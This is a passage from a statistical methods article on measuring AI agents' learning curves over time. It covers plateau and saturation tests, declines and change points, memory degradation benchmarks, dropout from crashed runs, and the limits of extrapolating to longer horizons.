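This test starts by assuming that the study was too short, much as an equivalence test starts by assuming a difference. Yuen and Musta (2026), in *Testing for Sufficient Follow‐Up in Survival Data With a Cure Fraction*, describe later tests that instead assume follow-up was sufficient. They consider it safer, when in doubt, to assume the study was too short, because wrongly assuming sufficient follow-up leads to wrong conclusions about the share of cured patients. Since late relapses are rare but possible, they also relax the definition of sufficient follow-up, requiring only that an uncured patient's chance of relapsing after the study be below a preset threshold, such as 1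 percent. This threshold plays the same role as the margin in an equivalence test.

Other methods use the fitted curve. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time* (2026) compares the last observed level of the relapse-free curve with the plateau that a fitted cure model predicts. If the observed level is still above the predicted one, the study was probably too short. For an agent, the evaluator can compare the last score with the fitted asymptote. After 80 tasks, the fitted hyperbola is still 9 points below its asymptote and the fitted exponential has almost reached its own, so the answer depends on the formula, and five checkpoints are too few to choose between them.

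These tests also make errors more often than they should. In simulations, *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (2023) found that a 1996 version of Maller and Zhou's test wrongly declared follow-up sufficient much more often than its nominal error rate allows, and that these errors became more frequent as follow-up grew longer. In a trial of 48 transplant patients with up to 1.6 years of follow-up, Mudunkotuwa and colleagues found that both the plot and the statistics supported a plateau when they cut the data at one year, where active monitoring ended, but neither did when they used all the data.

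Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, built a more fundamental counterexample. They simulated two groups of 2,500 patients in which everyone eventually relapses, so the true cured share is zero. The risk of relapse rises and falls in waves and comes close to zero around years 2.5, 6.5 and 10.5. When observation ended between years 2 and 3, the data passed the tests for a cured group and for sufficient follow-up, and a cure model estimated the cured share at 54 to 56 percent. When observation ended between years 6 and 7, the data passed both tests again, and the estimate was about 25 percent. An agent whose work changes with the seasons could produce the same pattern.

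Evaluators of agents can't use the test statistic unchanged. A relapse happens once, whereas a lineage can lose a skill and regain it, and the evaluator sees what changed only at the next checkpoint. The same burden of proof still applies, so a flat stretch supports a plateau only if it is long compared with the stretch in which the agent was still improving.

### A saturation rule for agents

Singh and colleagues needed a plateau rule for a practical reason. Their efficiency measure, points gained per dollar, shrinks when an agent stops improving but keeps spending, so they stop counting at an estimated saturation point:

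1. Fit a log-sigmoid curve to the held-out scores by maximum likelihood, treating the results as binomial.
2. Find the first checkpoint at which the fitted curve has completed 90 percent of its rise, and call this saturation.
3. If no checkpoint gets that far, extend the fitted curve to at most three times the cost already spent.
4. If the 90 percent point lies beyond that, declare that saturation can't be established, and report only the gain per dollar so far.

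An agent gets an efficiency of zero if 90 percent of its fitted rise is less than 10 points. GPT-5.6 Luna had an efficiency of zero on the combined curve for chess, Go and Hex. The rule was inconclusive for GPT-5.5, which was still improving slowly.

The rule's best feature is that it can return no verdict, since a rule with only two outcomes would have had to classify GPT-5.5 as either plateaued or still growing. The other steps depend on assumptions that may fail.

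The log-sigmoid curve always has a ceiling, so the fit will find one for any agent. The only safeguard is the limit of three times the cost, which is fairly loose. For the invented lineages, counting tasks instead of dollars, the hyperbola (a log-sigmoid with a steepness of 1) completes 90 percent of its rise after 180 tasks. That is 2.25 times the longest run, so the rule would accept a saturation point that nobody had observed. The logarithm fits almost as well and never saturates.

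The 90 percent point is also very sensitive to the steepness. If the curve completes half its rise at cost $C_{50}$ and has steepness $h$, it completes 90 percent at $C_{50} \times 9^{1/h}$. This is 3 times $C_{50}$ for a steepness of 2, 9 times for 1, and 81 times for 0.5.

The fitted curve also cannot fall, so a late decline lowers its ceiling and makes saturation appear to come earlier. In NetHack, the rule placed Claude Opus 5.5's saturation at checkpoint 11, when the fitted curve had completed 96 percent of its rise. The agent's mean score was 9,015 at checkpoint 10 but only about 5,800 over the last five checkpoints, after the wide swings described earlier. Singh and colleagues call this a variable plateau, but with ten games per checkpoint and one lineage, it could also be a slow decline.

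Singh and colleagues calculate uncertainty with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many sets of results from the fitted curve and refits each one. The simulations assume that the curve has the right shape, so the intervals can't reflect the risk that it doesn't. They acknowledge that their efficiency estimates depend on the assumptions of the fit and that extrapolated saturation points add uncertainty. The rule is reasonable for ranking models by efficiency, but it is much weaker support for a claim that an agent has stopped improving.

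### A flat stretch that ends

An agent can also pass every test for a plateau and still have a lot left to learn. Suppose its work consists of 210 kinds of situation. Ten common ones make up 80 percent of cases, so each has a probability of 8 percent. Two hundred rare ones share the other 20 percent, at 0.1 percent each. As in Novikov's model, the agent masters each situation for good the first time it meets it. If it fails at anything new, its expected score after $t$ tasks is

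$$L(t) = 1 - 0.8 \times 0.92^t - 0.2 \times 0.999^t.$$

| Tasks completed | Expected score | Rare situations met |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 2 |
| 50 | 80% | 10 |
| 100 | 82% | 19 |
| 200 | 84% | 36 |
| 400 | 87% | 66 |
| 1,000 | 93% | 126 |

By task 50 the agent has met almost all the common situations, and the score nearly stops rising. The gain from 50 to 100 tasks is 2.1 points, which is a plateau at an equivalence margin of 3 points, and an equivalence test with enough data would correctly detect it. But the gain per doubling then grows again, to 3.0 points between 200 and 400 tasks and 4.4 between 400 and 800, as the agent works through the rare situations. An equivalence test can therefore establish that the score was flat over one range of tasks, but not that it will stay flat over the next.

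The saturation rule does no better here. A log-sigmoid curve with a ceiling of 85 percent passes within about 1 point of the expected scores at 10, 20, 50 and 100 tasks. The curve completes 90 percent of its rise around task 40, so an evaluator who stopped at 100 tasks would report that the agent had saturated, but by task 1,000 the agent's expected score is 8 points above that ceiling.

At task 100, nearly every failure is on a situation the agent has never met, and about 181 of the 210 situations are still unmet. An evaluator can see that the agent still has plenty to learn by labeling each held-out task with its situation and recording which situations each lineage has already met. The apparent plateau also depends on the test mix. On a held-out test with equal numbers of all 210 situations, the same agent would score 9 percent after 50 tasks, 14 percent after 100 and 65 percent after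 1,000, with no plateau.

The model leaves out transfer between situations. Transfer would shorten the flat stretch, but part of it would remain because some rare cases need their own notes.

### What sets the ceiling

Even a genuine plateau can have several causes, and they support different conclusions. A test that is too easy, or that contains tasks nobody can solve, caps the score no matter what the agent has learned. A memory limit caps it when the agent has to discard an old note for each new one. The model may also be unable to do better, whatever notes it has.

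A memory limit can look like the flat stretch above. Suppose the agent can store notes on only 30 situations and always keeps the ten common ones. Its score will settle at $0.8 + 20 \times 0.001$, or 82 percent. An agent with unlimited memory also scores 82 percent after 100 tasks but keeps improving, so the two look the same in a run that ends at task 100. Forgetting can also set a ceiling. In the earlier example of an agent that levels off at 75 percent because it loses skills as fast as it gains them, halving the chance of forgetting raises the ceiling to 86 percent.

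Saved copies let the evaluator test these explanations by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible limit | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The test | Give copies from two checkpoints on the plateau a harder or broader test | The later copy scores higher |
| The memory budget | Let a copy continue with twice the storage | Its score starts rising again |
| The supply of new work | Let a copy continue on kinds of task it hasn't met | Its score on those kinds rises |
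| The model | Give a copy notes written by an expert or a stronger model | Its score barely changes |

The evaluator should also check whether the agent uses its notes. In Singh and colleagues' harder chess setting, GPT-5.5 used its saved files in 96 to 100 percent of the decisions where they were relevant at checkpoints 2 to 8, but in only 32 to 50 percent from checkpoint 9 onwards, although the files hadn't changed. Its opening book also kept choosing a pawn capture that its own notes and code checks ruled out, because the book chose the move before the checks ran. More experience could add more rules without changing that move. For the models that used their files at almost every relevant chess decision, 83 to 99 percent of the remaining failures happened while a relevant file was in use, so better files or better use of them would probably help more than reminders to open them. These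 figures rest on labels from another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked against execution logs, and they don't prove what caused the failures.

### Synergy's repeated passes

In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe their agent's learning curve as rising quickly and then slowing towards a plateau. The agent system, also called Synergy, stores a record of each finished task, including what the user wanted and a condensed script of what the agent did. For later tasks, it retrieves the most useful records based on how similar they are to the new task and how well they worked before. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues, scores rose from 63.0 to 82.6 percent with the model Qwen 3.5 and from 60.8 to 83.0 percent with Nex 1.1. On OpenRCA, a test of diagnosing faults in running systems, scores rose from 11.9 to 29.6 percent with Qwen 3.5.

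Nie and colleagues plot these scores against epochs, each of which is one pass over the full task set. After the first epoch the agent has seen every issue, and since it looks for records with a similar purpose, it will probably retrieve its own earlier attempt at the same issue. Fifteen epochs are 7,500 attempts at only 500 different tasks.

Over repeated attempts at the same 500 issues, an agent that only kept the scripts that had worked, and tried something else on the rest, would improve quickly at first and then level off at the share of issues it can ever solve. That ceiling is specific to these issues, and the agent could reach it without getting better at new ones. The curves may also include more general learning, but repeated tasks can't separate it from the reuse of saved scripts.

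The evidence for levelling off is mixed even on the paper's own terms. Nie and colleagues note that the curves kept climbing after epoch 5, more slowly, and they report what share of the total gain came by then, which was between 71 and 73 percent in all three runs. Assuming that each run's best score came in its last epoch, those shares translate into these gains per doubling of epochs:

| Run | Epochs | Gain per doubling, epochs 1 to 5 | Gain per doubling after epoch 5 |
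|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.5 | 15 | 6.0 points | 3.5 points |
| SWE-bench Verified, Nex 1.1 | 12 | 6.9 points | 4.9 points |
| OpenRCA, Qwen 3.5 | 8 | 5.5 points | 7.1 points |

The two software runs slowed but were still gaining more than 3 points per doubling. The OpenRCA run, which lasted only three more epochs, didn't slow by this measure. None of the three would count as a plateau at a 3-point margin.

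Nie and colleagues also gave a fresh agent the records from earlier runs of a third benchmark, OneMillion, and its mean score rose from 20.6 to 48.4. They present this as evidence that the experience transfers, but acknowledge that they tested this only within the same benchmark. Holding out 100 of the 500 software issues and testing the agent on them after every epoch would show how much of the rise carries over to new issues.

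## Declines, sudden jumps and runs that end early

The exponential, the hyperbola and the log-sigmoid curve can rise and level off, but they can't rise and then fall. When an agent improves and later gets worse, the best-fitting curve usually levels off between its peak and its later, lower scores. Suppose the four invented lineages continue past 80 tasks and their score drops to 50 percent at 160 tasks and 44 percent at 320.

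| Experience (tasks) | Observed | Closest curve that never falls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | 42% | 42% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | 56% | 50% |
| 160 | 50% | 50% |
| 320 | 44% | 50% |

The agents' scores have fallen 12 points from their peak, but the fitted curve levels off at task 40. Anyone who relied on the curve would overestimate the latest score by 6 points and see no reason to look for a fault.

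### Models that allow a decline

A piecewise model lets the curve change direction at a chosen amount of experience, the *change point*. Let $x$ again be the logarithm of experience and $c$ its value at the change point. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2\,(x - c)_+ + \gamma\,I(x > c),$$

where $(x-c)_+$ is zero before the change point and $x - c$ after it, and $I(x > c)$ switches from 0 to 1 there. The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the change in slope, and $\gamma$ is a sudden jump or drop. With a change point at 80 tasks and no jump, each doubling of experience multiplies the invented lineages' odds of success by about 1.3 before the change point and about 0.8 after it.

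Often the evaluator knows the change point from the logs, such as when the operator swapped the model or a website changed its layout. Two checkpoints on each side are then enough to estimate the slopes, and a third on each side lets the evaluator check that the line is straight. If the date of the change is unknown, the evaluator has to estimate it and can easily find a change that didn't happen. Singh and colleagues ran 12 ordinary held-out games at each of 21 checkpoints. If a lineage's true score stayed at 50 percent throughout, the largest drop between neighbouring checkpoints would typically still be about 35 points by chance. To get an accurate margin of error, the evaluator has to simulate the whole search on data without a change.

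Saved copies of an agent's memory can help show when a real drop in score happened. If the evaluator saved a copy every five tasks and the score fell between tasks 80 and 160, testing the copy from task 120 shows which half contains the drop, and three more tests narrow it to five tasks. This works only if the drop is large compared with the noise in each test and the score didn't recover in between.

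A forgetting term describes a gradual loss. In Novikov's version, described earlier, the agent gains a skill with probability $w$ and loses it with probability $u$, so the share mastered after $t$ encounters follows

$$L_{t+1} = L_t + w\,(1 - L_t) - u\,L_t,$$

and levels off at $w/(w+u)$. If the agent starts with an empty memory and $w + u$ is at most 1, this curve never falls. For a decline, one of the rates has to change, perhaps because a crowded memory makes the right note harder to find. In the earlier example with a ceiling of 75 percent, doubling $u$ to 0.4 lowers the ceiling to 60 percent, and an agent that had reached 75 percent sinks towards it.

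Average scores alone give poor estimates of $w$ and $u$. It is better to give the agent the same held-out tasks at every checkpoint and count how many change from success to failure and how many from failure to success, allowing for changes due to chance.

A spline makes the fewest assumptions about the shape of the curve. It joins short polynomial pieces smoothly at points called knots, and the fitting procedure usually penalises wiggles. It can follow a rise, a dip and a recovery, but it needs many checkpoints. With only five, a flexible spline can pass through every score and so fit the noise. Splines also tend to swing sharply up or down beyond the last checkpoint, so they are suitable for describing the observed scores but not for predicting later ones.

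### A ranking that reversed

Spencer gives an example of a decline that barely shows in an overall score. One of the systems he tested, the curated map, is a page of notes with a fixed size limit. A language model maintains it and removes low-priority entries when space runs out. Another, the provenance-typed graph, has no size limit. It stores facts as links between people and things and records who made each claim. A layered system combines the graph with a curated summary, and a plain baseline reads the whole history every time. The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly, with 324 answers per cell.

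| System | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated map | 81.2 | 79.6 | 78.4 |
| Graph | 75.9 | 79.0 | 90.4 |
| Layered system | 80.2 | 85.8 | 93.2 |
| Full history | 82.4 | 85.8 | 88.9 |

The map led the graph by 5 points after three weeks and trailed it by 12 after nine. Its overall score fell by only 3 points, because most questions don't depend on old material. But on questions about the earliest part of the history, its score fell from 96 to 72 percent, while the graph's rose from 94 to 100. Reading the full history gave the right answer to 160 of 162 such questions, so eviction caused the drop, not the length of the history. Eviction also kept the map's token use at about 1,180 per question throughout, while the graph and the layered system's token use for reading grew by about half.

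Answers about the same simulated user aren't independent, so the statistical test treats each of the six users as one observation. For each user, Spencer calculated how much the graph's lead over the map grew between weeks three and nine. The changes were 37.0, 20.4, 20.4, 16.7, 9.3 and 0 points. If the length of the history made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be positive or negative, so all $2^6 = 64$ patterns of signs would be equally likely. Because one change is zero, four of the 64 patterns are as extreme as the observed one, so $p = 4/64 = 0.063$. When a second AI judge from a different company regraded every answer, all six changes were positive, averaging 24.1 points, and $p$ fell to $2/64 = 0.031$, the smallest value possible with six users.

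The reversal is probably real for these simulated histories, since it remained after a change of judge and the eviction explains it. The six users provide somewhat less evidence than six independent users would, because four share one character type and two share another, and users of the same type have work histories built on a common outline. All the answers came from one model, Claude Haiku 4.5.

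### Four ways a memory degrades

A fourth system in Spencer's study searches a store of unlimited size for records similar to the question. It evicted nothing, but its score on early material still fell from 89 to 70 percent because newer records on similar topics crowded out the old ones. A falling score can therefore have different causes, and AgingBench, a benchmark from *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026), measures four of them separately. It generates 50 sessions of conversation containing known facts and asks fixed questions at ten checkpoints from session 8 to session 50. The agent reads its memory at each checkpoint without changing it.

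The table compares two memory designs, both using GPT-4o mini, with results averaged over 18 simulated histories. Naive RAG stores the raw conversation and retrieves passages from it. The consolidating memory is a text that the model keeps rewriting to fit a length limit. Higher numbers mean greater loss.

| Mechanism | How AgingBench measures it | Naive RAG | Consolidating memory |
|---|---|---|---|
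| Compression: rewriting drops details | Share of facts missing from memory at the end | 0% | 88% |
| Interference: similar entries crowd out the right one | Fall in accuracy on facts still in memory | 37 points | 16 points |
| Revision: the agent answers with an old value | Share of updated facts answered with a superseded value | 57% | 19% |
| Maintenance: an operation on the agent damages its memory | Extra facts lost, compared with a run without the operation | 0 points | 7 points |

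The raw store keeps everything but retrieves the wrong passage more and more often. The consolidating memory tracks updates well but discards most facts that never change. None of the ten memory systems was best on all four measures. Interference is also hard for a user to notice, because the agent seldom answers "I don't know" and more often gives a value that belongs to someone else.

The maintenance test is a good model for studying a known change point. At session 30, the researchers replaced the model that maintains the memory and kept the one that answers the questions. They compared the result with a paired run on the same history without the replacement, because a consolidating memory would have lost facts anyway. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had been maintaining such a memory, it lost an extra 64 percent of its stored facts after the handover to another model. Systems that keep raw passages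 barely changed. Zhu and colleagues found that a rewriting memory usually moves towards the level the new model reaches when it maintains the memory from the start, and that this level can be lower for a generally stronger model. In such runs, Haiku 5.5 lost 88 percent of the facts in this kind of memory and Haiku 4.5 lost 30 percent.

AgingBench measures recall of facts, so the declines it found don't necessarily apply to agents that store skills or tools. It may also understate how much agents lose. When the researchers gave the agent a task that required a remembered fact but didn't mention it, such as writing an email to the user's gym, accuracy fell further, and most of the faulty replies still looked complete.

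### Notes that go out of date

A memory can also lose value while its contents stay the same, because the world it describes has changed. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, tested this with 18 simulated applications, including a cinema's booking system and a robot that delivers parcels. In each application, an agent worked through a stream of 16, 24 or 32 tasks. At 26 points across the streams, something changed without notice. The cinema, for instance, cancelled some screenings and opened replacements, while its fares stayed the same. Twenty models did each stream twice, once keeping their notes and once with their memory emptied between tasks. GPT-6 Astra, for example, averaged 77.5 out of 100 with its notes and 25.9 without.

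Scores with memory rose along the stream, fell at the changes and then recovered. In the 24-task streams, the falls came at tasks 9 and 17. A doubling schedule, with checkpoints after 8 and 16 tasks and a last one after 24, would have missed both falls and produced a smoothly rising curve. The first two checkpoints come just before the changes, and the last comes well after the recovery.

How quickly agents recovered depended on what had changed. When resources moved or got new identifiers, the advantage from memory fell by 36 points at the first affected task and was back to its old level by the fourth. When the change affected which tool to use, the advantage initially fell by about the same amount, but at the fourth task it was still 8.7 points below its old level. The 8.7-point figure comes from only two applications, and Huang and colleagues ran each model once per application and condition,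 so the difference in recovery is suggestive at best.

The researchers also inspected the notes. In 487 cases, an agent had correctly recorded the information before it changed. The notes contained 21 percent of the replacement information after the first affected task and 65 percent after the fourth, while about 90 percent of the information that was still valid survived. Agents were therefore much better at keeping valid information than at replacing outdated information. Some corrections also didn't last. Among the completed updates that the researchers could follow for two more tasks, about 10 percent had part of the required information missing or wrong again after those tasks.

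### Gains that fade without a change in the environment

In *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning*, Guo, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested four agents that learn from their own play on three games, over 128 episodes. The games were Four in a Row, Othello on a small board, and CircleCat, in which the player places walls to trap a cat before it reaches the edge. The agents almost never won, so the researchers scored individual moves. One measure counts how often a player avoids a tempting move that is clearly worse than an alternative, such as an Othello move that flips the most discs but leaves the player with no moves later.

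People who hadn't played recently improved within about a dozen games. In Four in a Row, 11 of 12 chose better moves in critical positions by the end, and all nine CircleCat players got better at cutting off the cat's exits. The agents, though, improved over short stretches and then slipped back.

An agent's notes can grow without helping it, as happened with one CircleCat agent. Before episode 50, the agent's strategy text already included advice to seal the gaps that several escape routes share. In episode 50 the agent instead waited until the cat was next to the top edge, blocked one exit and lost. It then lengthened the text, but in episode 51 it let the cat reach the edge at the same cell.

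The study is better evidence that these agents failed to keep improving than that they lost skills, because an agent that never learned but whose scores fluctuated would look much the same. Win rates don't distinguish between these explanations. The agent EvolveR won one of its first ten games of Four in a Row and none of episodes 66 to 75, but a difference of one win is no evidence of decline. Guo and colleagues label those episodes the final ten, although play continued to episode 128.

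### Plateaus, dips and leaps

In 1899 the psychologists William Bryan and Noble Harter described telegraph students whose speed at receiving Morse code rose, stalled for weeks and then rose again. They proposed that skills form a hierarchy. Students learn to hear letters first and whole words and phrases later, and their progress stalls until the lower level is automatic. Later researchers had trouble reproducing the stall, and Fred Keller called it a phantom in 1958.

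In 2017, Wayne Gray and John Lindstedt argued that a person's performance often dips while they try out a new method and leaps once the method works. To find these periods in individual records, they used change-point analysis, which searches for the moments when the level or slope of a series shifts.

An agent that rewrites its own tools could easily get worse before it improves. A new tool with a bug lowers the score until the agent repairs it, after which the score may exceed the old level. An evaluator who stops during the dip will report a decline. To check whether the tool caused the dip, the evaluator can remove it from a saved copy of the agent and test again. If the score recovers, the tool was the cause, though it is still unknown whether the agent will fix it.

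In the gravitational-wave run in *EdgeBench*, two jumps in the total score each came from improving one part of it. The total is a weighted sum of five parts. Two signal waveforms count for 15 percent each, two spectrograms for 20 percent each, and a curve of the colliding objects' speed and separation for 30 percent. GPT-5.5 used 40 submissions to locate and align the signal, which brought its best score to 52.3. Feedback then pointed to the speed and separation curve as the weakest part. Between the fourth and fifth hours, five improvements raised that part from 64.2 to 89.0, which added 7.4 points to the total. In the final hours, most changes failed, but a few raised one waveform from roughly 47 to 95, which added another 7.2 points.

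Those two gains account for the whole rise from 52.3 to the final 67.0. Scores for the separate parts are more informative than the total because they show what the agent fixed and how much was left to gain. A piecewise curve of flat stretches and jumps describes a single run like this one more accurately than a smooth S-shaped curve.

### Runs that end early

Some lineages never reach the last checkpoint, because the software crashes, the money runs out or the provider's service fails. Suppose lineage 4 of the running example crashes between its tests at 40 and 80 tasks, and would otherwise have scored 44 percent.

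| Lineage | 40 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 68% |
| 2 | 52% | 60% |
| 3 | 48% | 52% |
| 4 | 42% | crashed |
| Average | 50% | ? |

The true average at 80 tasks is 56 percent. Averaging the three survivors gives 60 percent, so the gain since task 40 appears to be 10 points instead of 6. The curve is biased upward because the weakest lineage dropped out, and the bias grows as more weak lineages drop out. The survivors' average can also be too low if good notes make an agent spend more tokens per task, because the best lineages then run out of money first.

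Guo and colleagues removed incomplete or invalid sessions from their human data before analysing it. This is common practice, but if people who were losing were more likely to quit, the remaining sessions would make human learning look steadier than it was.

How much damage missing scores do depends on why they are missing. Statisticians distinguish three cases:

- *Missing completely at random* means that the cause has nothing to do with the scores. An example is a power cut that stops one machine. The survivors' average is unbiased but less precise.
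- *Missing at random* means that the cause depends only on information the evaluator recorded. An operator might shut down any lineage that scores below 45 percent in a test.
- *Missing not at random* means that the cause depends on the missing score itself. For example, a bad memory update after the test at 40 tasks might ruin the notes and also crash the agent.

The name of the middle case is misleading, since the scores aren't missing at random in the everyday sense. A mixed-effects model fitted to every recorded score, including those of lineages that later stopped, handles this case correctly if the rest of the model is right. The model uses lineage 4's earlier scores to infer how that lineage would have continued. In the example, a straight line through the survivors' scores at 40 and 80 tasks predicts about 43 percent for lineage 4, which gives an average of 56 percent. An evaluator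 who deletes the lineage's earlier scores along with the missing one loses this benefit.

If the scores are missing not at random, the prediction fails. Suppose the bad update would have left lineage 4 at 10 percent. The true average would then be 47.5 percent, but no one could work that out from the recorded scores.

### Counting failures as losses

A simple alternative is to score every crashed lineage as zero, which gives an average of 45 percent in the example. This assumes that a crashed agent is worth nothing, which is reasonable for an operator who needs the work done and has no one to restart it. The 45 percent combines a survival rate of three-quarters with an average score of 60 percent among the survivors. Reporting both figures is better, because an operator can fix crashes without improving the agent's skill.

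The assumption is risky in a safety evaluation. If a lineage crashes before a test of a dangerous skill, scoring it as zero may make the agent look less capable than it is, and someone could restart it. The evaluator can instead calculate the average twice, using the lowest and highest possible values for the missing score. If lineage 4 could have scored anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, the average lies between 45 and 70 percent. A claim that holds across that range doesn't depend on why the lineage crashed.

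### Modelling scores and dropout together

A joint model estimates the growth curve and the risk of stopping at the same time. One part is the usual mixed-effects model, in which lineage $j$ has expected log-odds of success $m_j(n)$ after $n$ tasks. The other part gives the lineage's risk of stopping at that point,

$$h_j(n) = h_0(n)\,\exp\bigl(\alpha\,m_j(n)\bigr),$$

where $h_0(n)$ is a baseline risk common to all lineages. If $\alpha$ is zero, stopping has nothing to do with skill. If it is −1, a lineage that scores 27 percent is 2.7 times as likely to stop as one that scores 50 percent. Because the same random effects enter both parts, a crash counts as evidence that the lineage was doing badly and pulls its estimated curve down. Medical researchers use such models when patients whose condition is worsening leave a trial early.

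The method needs many lineages and many crashes. One crash among four lineages gives almost no information about $\alpha$. With so little data, the evaluator can fix $\alpha$ at several plausible values, such as 0, −1 and −2, and report how much the curve changes. Even a large study can't fully check the link between skill and stopping, because the scores needed to check it are missing.

An evaluator can often recover an agent's missing score, which a medical researcher can't do for a patient who has left the study. The last memory saved before the crash still exists, so the evaluator can test it, or restart the lineage from it and let it continue. Whether to count the restart depends on the claim. If a lineage crashed because its notes grew too long, it will probably crash again, and restarting it from an earlier copy shows what the agent could do with help from its operator.

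Service failures need a different remedy because they pause the lineage's work but leave the lineage intact. Work can resume when the provider recovers, so the outage doesn't affect a curve plotted against tasks. A curve plotted against hours flattens during the outage, even if the agent learns as fast as ever per task. The EdgeBench paper suggests that service interruptions may partly explain why GPT-5.4's later scores departed from the curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours. If the evaluator logs when each interruption starts and ends, the growth-curve model can account for the pauses with a known change point at each one.

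## Claims about horizons longer than any tested run

The owner of the hypothetical agent wants to run it for 400 tasks, but the longest test stopped at 80. The *extrapolation ratio* is the horizon a claim covers divided by the longest horizon tested, so a claim about task 400 has a ratio of 5. The three curves fitted earlier to the five checkpoints give different predictions for task 400.

| Curve | Score after 80 tasks | Score after 400 tasks | 95 percent interval at 400 tasks |
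|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 55% | 55% | 49 to 68% |
| Hyperbola | 56% | 63% | 53 to 80% |
| Logarithm | 56% | 75% | 61 to 94% |

The intervals come from the method used earlier for the asymptote, applied to the score at task 400. They assume 1,000 independent attempts, and differences between lineages would widen all three intervals.

An evaluator who fitted only the exponential would report an interval of 49 to 68 percent. That interval reflects uncertainty about the exponential's parameters but not about whether the exponential is the right curve, so it excludes the 75 percent predicted by the logarithm, which fits about as well. Collecting more results at the same checkpoints can make this problem worse. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, the exponential's interval would shrink to roughly 54 to 59 percent and the logarithm's to roughly 70 to 80 percent. The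 two intervals would no longer overlap, yet the data would favour the logarithm by a factor of only about 1.5.

Model averaging, which weights each curve by how well it fits, is one way to include the disagreement. All three curves have three parameters and nearly the same error, so Akaike weights give each about a third. The averaged predicted score at 400 tasks is 64 percent, with an interval of roughly 50 to 90. However, the weights reflect the fit up to task 80, and a curve that fits well there can be badly wrong at task 400.

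The evaluator can avoid weighting the curves by reporting an envelope from the lowest lower limit to the highest upper limit, which here is 49 to 94 percent. The logarithmic curve passes 100 percent after about 3,500 tasks, but it can still be accurate at 400, so this failure isn't enough reason to drop it. Dropping it would narrow the envelope to 49 to 80 percent. The logistic regression on the logarithm of experience, which can't pass 100 percent, gives 69 percent at 400 tasks, more than the exponential and the hyperbola give.

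Both methods cover only the curves on the evaluator's list, and none of these three curves can fall. In an earlier example, the same lineages declined after task 80 and scored 44 percent at task 320, below the whole envelope.

### The average agent and the next one

All of these are confidence intervals for the average over lineages, so they narrow as the evaluator adds lineages. A prediction interval for the score of one new lineage can never become narrower than the real spread between lineages.

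Rosel, Puchol and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Latent Growth Curves*, analysed records of 141 people who practised a simulated air traffic control task over six trials. With an exponential curve, the average ceiling was 35.3 points with a standard error of about 1, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 33 to 37. The individual ceilings had a standard deviation of 9.8, so the 95 percent interval for one person's ceiling is ten times as wide, from about 16 to 54. Recruiting more people would hardly change the interval for one person.

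The difference is just as large for agents. Suppose the four invented lineages score 68, 60, 52 and 44 percent after 80 tasks, the milder of the two cases described earlier. The confidence interval for the average is 40 to 72 percent, while the prediction interval for a fifth lineage on the same 50-task test is 19 to 93 percent. Both intervals are at a ratio of 1, so neither involves any extrapolation. If the lineages also improve at different speeds, the prediction interval widens with every additional task.

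A company that runs thousands of copies and cares about their total output needs the average, while someone who will rely on one agent needs the prediction interval. A safety evaluator may need something stricter than either, because the worst of many agents can matter most. If each of 20 independent agents has a 2.5 percent chance of scoring above its interval, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent.

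### EdgeBench's forecast

An evaluator can check an extrapolation by leaving the later data out of the fit. *EdgeBench* fitted a log-sigmoid curve to each of five models' average scores over the first 6.5 hours of work, extended the curve to hour 12, and compared it with the held-out scores. The root-mean-square error was below 1 point on the 100-point scale for all five models. The extrapolation ratio was 12/6.5, or about 1.85.

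The forecast was easier than it may sound, because most of the learning came early. Average scores rose by 2.0 points (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) to 4.5 points (GLM-5.1) between hours 6 and 12. Judging from the scores at two-hour intervals, predicting no change after hour 6.5 would have given an error of about 1.3 to 2.6 points. The forecast's error of less than 1 point is better than that, though the improvement may be small for DeepSeek.

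A tougher comparison is a rival curve. Fitting a logarithmic curve to the published averages at 2, 4 and 6 hours and extending it to 12 hours gives these forecasts:

| Model | Logarithmic forecast for hour 12 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.6 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8 | 39.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | 37.3 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.7 | 31.0 |

The logarithm overshoots by up to 3 points for four of the five models and is almost exactly right for GLM-5.1. Hiding the later hours therefore gives some evidence that most of these averages bend as the log-sigmoid does. It doesn't distinguish the log-sigmoid from the other S-shaped curves, because the researchers compared those curves only on full runs.

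The result also applies to a best-so-far score, which cannot decline, measured within one long task and averaged over 134 tasks. A study of held-out scores from agents with persistent memory has to allow for declines, and it will rarely have as many tasks to average over.

The researchers also ran some models for 28 and 72 hours, and the log-sigmoid fitted those averages closely too. But they fitted the curves to the full runs, so the close fits aren't forecasts. Fitting a curve to the first 12 hours of the 72-hour runs and checking it against the rest would test forecasting at a ratio of 6. That test would cover only the 18 tasks and two models in those runs, but its ratio would be much higher than 1.85.

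### Forecasting one's own data

An evaluator with several checkpoints can run the same test without any new experiments:

1. Before fitting anything, list the candidate curves and choose the largest forecasting error that would still leave the decision unchanged.
2. Fit each curve to the checkpoints up to a cut-off, and forecast every later checkpoint.
3. Move the cut-off earlier and repeat, so that the extrapolation ratio grows.
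4. At each ratio, record the error and whether the interval contained the observed score.
5. If there are enough lineages, fit the curves to some of them and forecast the others, which also tests the prediction interval.

If checkpoints double up to 320 tasks, cut-offs at 160, 80 and 40 tasks give ratios of 320 to the cut-off of 2, 4 and 8. The cut-off at 40 leaves only four checkpoints (0, 10, 20 and 40) for fitting a three-parameter curve, so its forecasts will be rough.

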